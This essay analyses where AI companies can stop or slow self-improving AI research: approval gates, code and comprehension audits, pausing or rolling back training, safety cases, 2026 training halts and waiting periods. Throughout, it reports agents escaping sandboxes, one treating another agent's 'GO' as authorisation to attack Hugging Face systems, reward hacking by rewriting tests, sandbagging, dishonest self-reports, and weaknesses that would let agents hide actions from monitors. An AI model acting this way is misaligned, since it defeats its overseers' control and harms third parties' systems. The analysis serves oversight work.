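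The delay depends on who gives the permission. In a hypothetical task, an agent issues 500 commands, 25 of which need approval. A reviewing model that takes two seconds for each adds 50 seconds. A person who takes three minutes for each adds an hour and a quarter, which comes to 1,500 hours of work for 1,200 agents. So people can approve only a few kinds of action, and the company has to choose them well. The folders that carried the agents' messages required only permission to install software, which every agent had. Requiring approval for elevated permissions would probably not have stopped the messages.

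The approval must also come from somewhere the agents can't write to. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, noting in its reasoning that it should do no unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and carried on.

Review before a merge comes later, when an agent proposes to add its code to the version that everyone uses. The work is easy to undo at this point, since rejecting the proposal leaves the shared code unchanged. However, many companies run automatic tests on proposed code before anyone reviews it. On 13 July, agents submitted a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private projects. This started the automatic tests, which ran the agents' code even though nobody ever merged the change. Review before a merge therefore works only if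 those tests run in isolation.

Before a large experiment starts, an approver can examine its design, permissions and budget without reading any reasoning. There are far fewer experiments than commands, so the approver can spend an hour on each, although the researchers have to wait. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. An approver could have removed the unsolved tasks or lowered the reasoning limit. Either change would have made the test less useful, because OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of its models' abilities and some of the unsolved tasks may be solvable.

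The National Law Review recommends documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor. But an approver judges a plan, and agents may later depart from it. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about when it resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found a new way to the internet the next day.

An audit of the finished work can cover everything that happened, but it is expensive. METR and Redwood's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data still lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Their findings came out six weeks too late to stop this attack, though they can help prevent another.

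### What happens to review when output doubles

AI-written code is straining merge review, the gate that software companies know best. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

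| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

The whole company's output grew by a factor of 3.1, because more people were submitting code, while the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. People did more reviewing in total, and the number of changes that received a written comment rose by about two thirds. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved twice as many as before without comment.

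He and colleagues found no decline in code quality, although a simple account of failed review would predict one. The share of changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They also found no clear rise in bug fixes during the two weeks after AI-written changes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the old human reviews may have achieved little.

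These measures are too weak to settle the matter, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A high merge rate means less once approval is easier to get. The share of changes reversed can fall simply because the total number of changes is growing, and each developer reversed 1.4 times as many changes as before. Neither measure captures outages or code that is hard to maintain. AI companies face a further problem because developers reverse a change only after noticing that something is wrong. A flaw in the code that scores a future model may break nothing for months, then show up in how that model behaves.

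The company in the study sells ordinary business software, but similar evidence comes from projects closer to AI research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with visible AI use and 46% for other changes. Spreading a fixed number of comments over 2.83 times as much code would cut the rate to 35%, so the figures are consistent with reviewers giving about the same total attention as before to much more code.

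However, people in the same projects kept reviewing about 80% of changes without detected AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was usually several points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Rates were lowest for accounts that submit changes in bulk, with people reviewing less than 30% of their changes, down from about half. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI without explicit review.

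### Examining the people who approved the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether anyone still understands the work. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions, and question the people responsible for it in a format like an oral exam, which might last 90 minutes. The audit takes place at short notice so that nobody has time to cram, and the researchers can't use AI to produce their answers.

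They have to explain in depth how the work is designed, what the code does and why they made their choices. They also have to understand the findings and any odd results well. They don't have to explain why the neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably. No one person needs to know everything, but at least one member of the group must have understood each important part when the group approved it.

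A team can pass with minor gaps, and if it fails in a less important part of the work, it may get a conditional pass with a deadline to fix the problem. If a team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has repaired its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place by its deadline, the same restrictions apply until it does, and an appeal doesn't suspend them.

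Auditing whether people understand new code gives a company a reason to halt that doesn't depend on reading a model's computation. For example, an engineer might have two hundred lines of scoring code that pass every test. An auditor could ask her what each part is for, and if neither she nor her colleagues can explain some part, the new code stays out of use. The audit wouldn't catch a flaw if everyone misunderstood the code in the same way.

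Auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If *f* is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Audits on this scale can reveal that a research group has widely lost track of its work, but they are unlikely to catch one bad change. If a company has 1,000 contributions in a quarter and audits 17 at random, it has a 1.7% chance of examining any particular one. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing risky work, such as changes that agents wrote quickly and nobody commented on.

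There is better evidence that using AI can weaken people's understanding of their work than that audits would help. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. They also cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully, which suggests that the prospect of an audit might help by itself. No AI company has tried such an audit. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months and some 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours of the company's time. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits had failed to detect the gaps.

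It is also hard to keep the examiners independent. Few people are qualified to examine frontier research, and most of their access depends on the goodwill of the companies whose work they might have to fail. A company under pressure to release could also gradually weaken the standard.

### Can automated reviewers absorb the volume?

The obvious reply is that AI should review what AI writes, since an automated reviewer doesn't tire and can read all the changes as fast as agents produce them. The software company's results partly support this, since the share of changes that were reversed didn't rise as automated review spread to 84% of changes. Some researchers want to automate AI research without any human inspection, although Bodkin and colleagues note that they still regard its safety as an open problem.

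But several reviewers may make the same mistake. Suppose three automated reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three together miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But if 10% of all flaws are of a kind that none of them ever recognises, and their other misses are independent, together they miss about 10.1%, more than twelve times as many. Adding a hundred more reviewers of the same sort would still leave that 10% undetected.

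A reviewer is likely to miss the same flaws as the author when both are copies of the same model or learned from similar data. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon has written that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of Astra to read Astra's output. In an improvement loop, agents may also write the reviewing program, so one flaw could weaken the check on all later changes.

A company can measure how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap by planting known flaws and counting how many get past every reviewer. It could also direct an agent to sabotage an experiment and see whether the review system detects it, as Chan and others have proposed. Reviewers from different companies should share fewer blind spots, though a company may not want to show its research code to a competitor's model. People can also keep reviewing the small part of the code that the other checks depend on,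 which includes the scoring programs, the permission gate and the automated reviewers. This human review is hard to replace because planted flaws only test for mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

If a bad action gets past every gate during training, its effects can outlast the task. In a training run for the model behind most of the July attack, agents sometimes worked around missing or broken tools by probing the systems around them, and the scoring program rewarded some of those attempts. OpenAI found that the probing became more common during the run. Restoring the files an agent had changed would not have removed this tendency, because training had already altered the weights.

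## Stopping a training run or a weight update

A training update changes a model's weights, or trained parts attached to the model, in a way that lasts beyond the current task. If training builds in a bad behavior, that behavior carries over to every copy of the model, every later task and any model later trained from it. But the change takes effect at an identifiable moment, when one step of the training program replaces the old weights with new ones. A company can stop the program before that step, and it can keep a copy of the old weights, called a saved checkpoint, in case it needs to go back.

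In reinforcement learning, a simple update works as follows. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a scoring program gives each attempt *y*ᵢ a reward *r*ᵢ. The training program then replaces the weights *w* with

*w* + η Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(*y*ᵢ)

Here *r̄* is the average reward, ∇ log *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the direction to move the weights to make attempt *y*ᵢ more likely, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a coding task fail without cheating and receive a reward of 0, while the eighth rewrites the test and receives 1. The average is 0.125, so the update makes the cheating attempt more likely, with a factor of +0.875, and each of the other attempts less likely, with a factor of −0.125.

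If somebody stops the program after it scores the eight attempts but before it updates the model, the company loses those attempts and the model learns nothing from them. This works just as well if the model reasoned in latent computation, because the model still learns only when the program carries out the update. But a large run makes thousands of updates, too many for a person to approve one by one, so in practice people make decisions about a whole run or long stretches of it.

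### From approving a run to discarding its result

Before a run starts, there is nothing to undo, and refusing it loses only time. An approver can examine the tasks, the scoring programs and the tools the model will have, and set the conditions under which the run must stop. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, required safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level. Only the top level, "Critical", also required them during development. Under that version, GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for AI self-improvement would not have put any condition on its training.

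Staff can copy a saved checkpoint to separate machines and test it there while training continues. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts at the start, and each update raises the odds of cheating by 5%. It will cheat in about 10% of attempts after 50 updates and 57% after 100. A hundred test tasks would have a 63% chance of showing at least one case at the start, and would almost certainly show several at update 50. If the tests at update 50 take as long as 30 more updates, the model will be cheating in a third of attempts by the time anyone sees the results.

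Suspending the run stops further learning and lets the company resume it later. For an exact restart, the company has to save more than the weights, including the training program's running averages and its place in the data. OpenAI's Control Room system stops research workloads from producing further model output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. In reinforcement learning, stopping output also ends the weight updates, because the training program soon has no new attempts to score. It wouldn't by itself stop pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, because the model doesn't need to generate text at that stage.

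Rolling back means replacing the current weights with an earlier checkpoint. In the example, going back from update 100 to update 50 would leave a model that still cheats in 10% of attempts. The team therefore has to find out when the cheating began, which may be long before anybody noticed it. It also has to fix the scoring program, or the model will learn to cheat again after the restart. Restoring old weights also doesn't undo what a model has already done elsewhere. For example, the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other on a package server in May would have survived any rollback of the model that wrote them.

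The company can also discard the result. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes. OpenAI kept the base model produced by pretraining and hopes to run new reinforcement learning on it. Restarting from there makes sense if reinforcement learning caused the faults, but they may return if they came from pretraining.

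Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest were aligned in this case. A model that sometimes deceived its developers but that customers loved would be harder to give up.

### What OpenAI wants to show before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. On 29 September OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", its guidelines for writing safety cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside or outside the company, and that OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier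 AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

The technical part of the guidelines amounts to four claims that a company would have to defend.

| Claim | Evidence | Dependence on readable reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The run won't reward bad behaviour | Reviews of the training data by people and agents, better scoring programs, analysis of earlier runs | Moderate, since some cheating shows only in the reasoning |
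| The model behaves acceptably so far | Alignment tests, stress tests, counts of how often it recognises a test | High |
| The model can't get out | Attacks on the sandbox and connected services, using saved checkpoints | Low |
| Somebody will notice trouble and stop the run | Live monitoring, an alert to a person on call, an automatic pause, records that agents can't alter | High |

Other rules apply to people. In thezvi's summary, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run, and staff who dissent record beforehand how it might go wrong. The company must be able to pause and roll back, and it investigates the root cause of any misaligned behaviour.

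OpenAI recommends withholding the chain of thought from automated graders, the programs that set the rewards, so that training doesn't teach a model to hide its cheating. A company could still create the same pressure by accident. Suppose a model cheats in ten of a hundred attempts, its reasoning mentions the cheating in eight of those, and a monitor removes the eight before the update. Only the other two can still earn a reward for cheating, so the update strengthens cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. It is safer to respond to the eight flags by suspending the run and fixing the task that rewarded cheating.

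OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes live monitoring that works in stages. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

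The investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, so the system catches a violation only if both stages detect it. If the classifiers pass on 90% of violations and the investigators recognise 90% of those, the system catches 81%. With a model that reasons in vectors, the classifiers could run as before once staff had fitted them to that model, but the investigators would have only its actions to examine.

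OpenAI also evaluates monitorability during training, and a company could stop a run when monitorability falls. If the monitor that scored 0.79 on the g-mean² measure caught only half of the next checkpoint's violations, its score would drop to about 0.50. A rule to suspend the run below 0.6 would then apply even if no one had caught the model doing harm, but the rule would be only as reliable as the constructed tests used to compute the score.

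### Arguing about a model that doesn't exist yet

A conventional safety case concerns a system whose design is known. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to the deployment of a system in a given context. A training run changes the system while the safety case still applies, so the approver has to accept claims about a model that nobody has tested. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts training as part of the development that a company should be able to justify, but it is mainly about internal deployment.

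In August OpenAI responded to this difficulty by studying smaller training runs before it started its largest one. The approver then has some evidence, but has to extrapolate from it to the largest run. OpenAI says the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the cleanest argument against catastrophe was probably that models weren't capable of causing one, and that it was not yet obvious how to rule out some threats once AI systems had sophisticated strategic abilities. That argument is now harder to make. By August 2026, OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so a case for training it has to show that the model won't use such abilities or can't use them unnoticed.

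Thezvi welcomes the guidelines but objects that they work by listing known risks, which gives no protection against unlisted ones. He doesn't think following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if the sandbox blocked it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. That seems right for a training run, because an update can reinforce the habit of trying whether or not the attempt succeeds.

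Several layers of protection can also make an argument look stronger than it is. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that a run produces a badly misaligned model, a 10% chance that such a model escapes, and a 10% chance that nobody notices. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 1,000. But a model skilled enough to break out of a sandbox is probably better than average at avoiding notice. If the second and third figures should be 30% and 50%, the risk is 15 in 1,000.

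A safety case is still useful for halting a run because it puts the assumptions in writing before anything goes wrong. If the case assumes that the model has no internet access, it fails as soon as the model gets access, and the run should stop. Nobody has to prove that the model meant harm or work out what it was computing. This is a considerable advantage when the computation cannot be read, provided that the company has agreed in advance to halt the run if an assumption fails.

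### The training halts of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run. According to its September post "Path to Astra", the hold lasted until 28 August. Many other Astra jobs also stayed paused in August until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

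Anthropic reported on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules a model practises with, so suspending some environments changes what a model can learn without stopping all training. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a second halt, which postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company's small-scale research continued.

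| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Exemptions | Restart test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August pause | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Training outside that group | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, held run | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
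| OpenAI, September pause | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Agents attacking the company's own defences | Repair of the flaws they found; better monitoring and shutdown |
| Anthropic, suspended environments | Followed reports that its models had hacked real systems in tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk environments | Unclear |
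| Anthropic, delayed pretraining | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Small-scale research | The company's judgement in January of its safety and security progress |

None of the triggers in the table required anyone to read a model's reasoning, because a company can notice an attack or a forbidden connection, or measure hacking skill, without doing so. But an attack or a connection stops the run only after it has happened. Anthropic's November delay avoided this problem because it didn't wait for a trigger, but it depended on the company choosing to delay.

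Halting training also lets the faster research cycle continue. Suppose small-scale research makes the training recipe 3% more efficient each week. After six weeks the recipe is about 19% more efficient, and a run that would have taken 60 days takes 50. A six-week halt therefore delays the finished model by 32 days instead of 42. Anthropic's delay may have slowed research more than in this example, because the company moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and was moving over 100 more.

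According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to judge how much safer this made the next run without knowing how serious the issues were. The company will delay further if it isn't satisfied in January, but it decides for itself what would be satisfactory.

Amodei thinks a full stop to AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. People planning for a later emergency therefore can't assume that Anthropic will make the same choice again.

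### How OpenAI's September pause ended

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, OpenAI had taken more than eight days to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

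The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause. Counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, the date in OpenAI's November account.

Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, some of which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, reported the software flaws to the maintainers, and tightened its network restrictions. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

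OpenAI restarted training without claiming that escape was impossible. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said only that it had found no easy way for its agents to escape while also hiding their behaviour from its monitoring. A skilled agent might still find a difficult route, and the company would then rely on its monitors, which work better when they can read the reasoning.

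Outside checks give further reason for caution. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders could not question the evidence before training resumed.

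The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. In his view, OpenAI instead assumes that its reinforcement learning must take place and then tries to minimise incidents. By Heelan's standard, the results of the red-team exercise might not have justified a restart. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not damage that might be unbounded.

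### What a clean test can miss

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults showed up in tests. A checkpoint that passes is harder to interpret, because the tests may have been too short, too few or too easy for the model to recognise as tests.

In July OpenAI described a model that had been told to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The project it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and used it to submit the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A ten-minute test of the new model would have shown nothing wrong, and so would an hour-long test in a sandbox without the hole, unless somebody examined the failed attempts.

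If a checkpoint behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, there would be about 1,000 cases in the next million attempts in the training run. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in training, which is doubtful for models that often recognise when they are being tested.

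A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards among the areas for which the company was still developing evaluations. A monitor may catch the model deciding to fail if it reasons in text, but if it reasons in vectors, the tester sees only a wrong answer and can't easily tell whether the model failed on purpose.

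One partial remedy is to train a copy of the checkpoint briefly on a few dozen correct solutions. If the copy's score rises far more than training on so few examples could explain, the model probably had the ability already. If the score doesn't jump, that is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. The method also needs someone who can supply correct solutions to tasks at the edge of the model's ability. Ideally, the main run is suspended during the test, because the result is of little use if the model has changed much in the meantime.

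### Gains that need no large training run

An agent can improve while its weights stay the same. Suppose it solves 40% of coding tasks on its first try. If an engineer lets it try three times and adds a tool that recognises correct solutions, the agent will solve about 78% (1 − 0.6³), assuming the tries are independent. Better prompts, stored notes and shared code can have similar effects. OpenAI acknowledged in its April 2025 update that models sometimes improve without major new training runs. A gate on training would not detect these gains, and restoring an old checkpoint would leave the new tools and notes in place.

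To catch such gains, a company would have to test the whole agent, including its tools and memory, and base its limits on what that agent can do. It could run a fixed set of research tasks every week and require a new approval when the score rose by a set amount, whatever the cause. Weekly tests would miss a tool that somebody added on Monday and used for a dangerous experiment on Tuesday. Testing after every change would be more reliable, but agents may change their own notes every few minutes.

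A company can still block part of this improvement later by suspending training. Once the agent solves 78% of tasks with three tries, its successful attempts become good training data, and an update can teach the next model to solve more of those tasks on the first try. Without the update, the gains stay temporary, although the agents can still use their tools during the suspension.

Small trained add-ons are harder to place, because they do change trained parameters but cost very little. A common method leaves a table of weights *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

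*W* + *BA*

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. *B* might have 5,000 rows and eight columns, and *A* eight rows and 5,000 columns. Together they would contain 80,000 numbers to train, 0.32% as many as *W*. Training the links in RecursiveMAS cost $4.27. If a company required approval only for runs costing more than $1 million, its staff could train such links without approval, and could do so more than 230,000 times for $1 million.

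An add-on this small probably can't give a model what a large run would, but it can still undo safety training. Huzaifa and colleagues found that newly trained links made systems of otherwise unchanged models much more willing to comply with harmful requests. The cost of an update is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs review. But requiring senior approval for each one is impractical, since researchers may train hundreds of small variants in a week and discard nearly all of them.

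A company could instead let staff train add-ons freely in isolation and control which ones enter its shared research tools. The program that loads a model would compute a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and load only files whose fingerprints are on an approved list. Testers would add a fingerprint only after testing the add-on with the model and the other parts it will work with. The agents must be unable to change the loading program. This method can't cover test-time training, in which the weights change after the model has loaded. For that, the company could limit how many updates a session may make and delete the changed weights when the session ends.

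## Delaying a new model's use in building the next one

A company can use the list of approved files that keeps untested add-ons out of its research tools to keep out a whole new model as well. When a training run ends, the new model is a set of weights in storage and has written no code for its successor. If the weights stay there, the company has to build the next model without the new one's help. The company can impose this delay without reading the model's computation, and it has nothing to undo if it later decides against using the model.

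A rule that delays a model's release limits only when outsiders can use it, so a company can obey the rule and still use the model immediately in its own research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, repeats claims by unnamed insiders that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more capable than any they have shipped. If the claims are true, no release rule has restricted the models best able to speed up AI research. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and also delayed the full internal deployment of one. Only the delay in internal deployment directly slows recursive self-improvement.

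### The 14-day rule and the proposed law

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders with employee-like access), a speed limit (a waiting period) to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, which the company hopes to formalise over time.

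| | Anthropic's own rule | Proposed law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 14 days from the end of training | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Models covered | Each model that advances the frontier | Frontier models with a large gain in capability |
| Use that has to wait | Research meant to make later models more capable | The same |

Anthropic exempts safety and security work from the 14-day wait. Mynavi News reports that a model can start this work once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

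The wait also keeps a new model out of the research when nobody makes a decision, for example because the responsible manager is ill or still waiting for test results. Without the wait, the model would join unless somebody objected in time. That default returns on the fifteenth day unless the company also requires someone to approve the model's research use.

### How many generations fit in a year

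If building a generation takes *G* days and the wait is *W* days, the number of generations that fit in a year is at most

365 / (*G* + *W*)

| Days to build a generation (*G*) | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Close to 0 | No ceiling | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 14-day wait cuts the number of generations built in a given period by about a fifth when each takes 60 days to build, and by two thirds when each takes a week. The rule would therefore slow a company only a little at today's pace, when Anthropic's runs finish a month or two apart, and much more if AI learns to build successors quickly. This is the best argument for adopting it early. Amodei's comparison with a reactor's control rod fits the bottom row, where only the wait limits the pace.

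The ceilings depend on the company having one line of models, never overlapping its work on two generations, and getting no larger gain from each generation than before. A company could break each of these conditions.

Extra model lines matter least. They produce more models in total, but they don't shorten the *G* + *W* days between each model and the next one it helps to build.

Overlapping work shortens the time between successive models. Suppose a company must wait 14 days before using a finished model to help build the next one. A model takes 30 days to build, but its predecessor's help is useful only in the last ten, when staff and agents write the reinforcement learning tasks. The company can therefore start building the next model before the wait is over and finish it ten days after the wait ends. Each model is then ready 24 days after the previous one instead of 44, so the company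 can build 15 in a year instead of eight.

A company could also try to make each model a bigger improvement on the last. If a generation normally takes 30 days (*G* = 30), a 90-day wait makes it take four times as long. If each model used to be 10% better than the last, it would have to be about 46% better (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46) to keep up the old pace. Some of that increase is likely, because the company would have four times as long to collect improvements for each model. Bigger jumps would also make testing harder, because testers would have fewer intermediate models to learn from.

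In Burtsev's model, a lead doubles about every 1.9 years if the reproduction number *R* is 1.2 and improvements take half a year to return as better research. Adding a 14-day delay would lengthen the doubling time to about two years, and a 90-day delay to 2.8 years. Either delay slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because *R* stays at 1.2.

### Older models keep working

During the wait, people continue the research with the company's existing models, which may be nearly as good as the new one. Suppose research goes 1.8 times as fast with the existing models as it would without AI, and 2 times as fast with the new one. In a 14-day wait, the company completes 90% of the work that it would have done with the new model, so it loses 1.4 days. In a 90-day wait, it loses nine days.

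The more the new model improves on the current one, the more time the company loses by waiting to use it. If the current model doubles the speed of research and the new one would quadruple it, a 14-day wait sets research back seven days and a 90-day wait sets it back 45. The wait therefore slows research most after a large and surprising gain, when people most need time to study the model. It hardly slows the company after a routine upgrade, so it is easy to accept but does little to reduce the general pace of AI research.

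How much the wait slows a company depends on how much of its progress comes from AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the steep improvement in its pretraining in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. The two claims concern different measures, but if both are roughly right, the same rule would slow Anthropic more than OpenAI.

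Gains from better tools, stored instructions and small add-ons escape the rule altogether, unless it counts the result as a new model.

### Deciding which models have to wait

"Advances the frontier" could mean better than every other model in the world, or better than the company's own best. Under the first meaning, a company slightly behind its rivals could replace a weak research model with a much stronger one without waiting, as long as a rival had a better one. The company would also have to guess how good its rivals' unreleased models were. The company's own best model is the more sensible baseline for a rule about self-improvement.

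A company then needs a measure of "better". OpenAI has proposed one that is available as soon as pretraining ends. This is log-perplexity, also called loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens in a test text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time, and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better.

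In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal figures and argued that developers should use the measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The figures come from a fixed portion of OpenAI's own code that its models had not trained on. The middle column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

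| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, of a kind OpenAI can't predict |

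Loss is an appealing trigger for a waiting period because testers can measure it without reading any reasoning and before the model has worked as an agent. A rule could require a wait for every model whose loss is at least, say, 0.01 lower than the company's previous best.

A wait that depended on loss alone might have let through nearly all the progress OpenAI's models made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between the two models, which came out almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became useful agents, almost entirely through training after pretraining.

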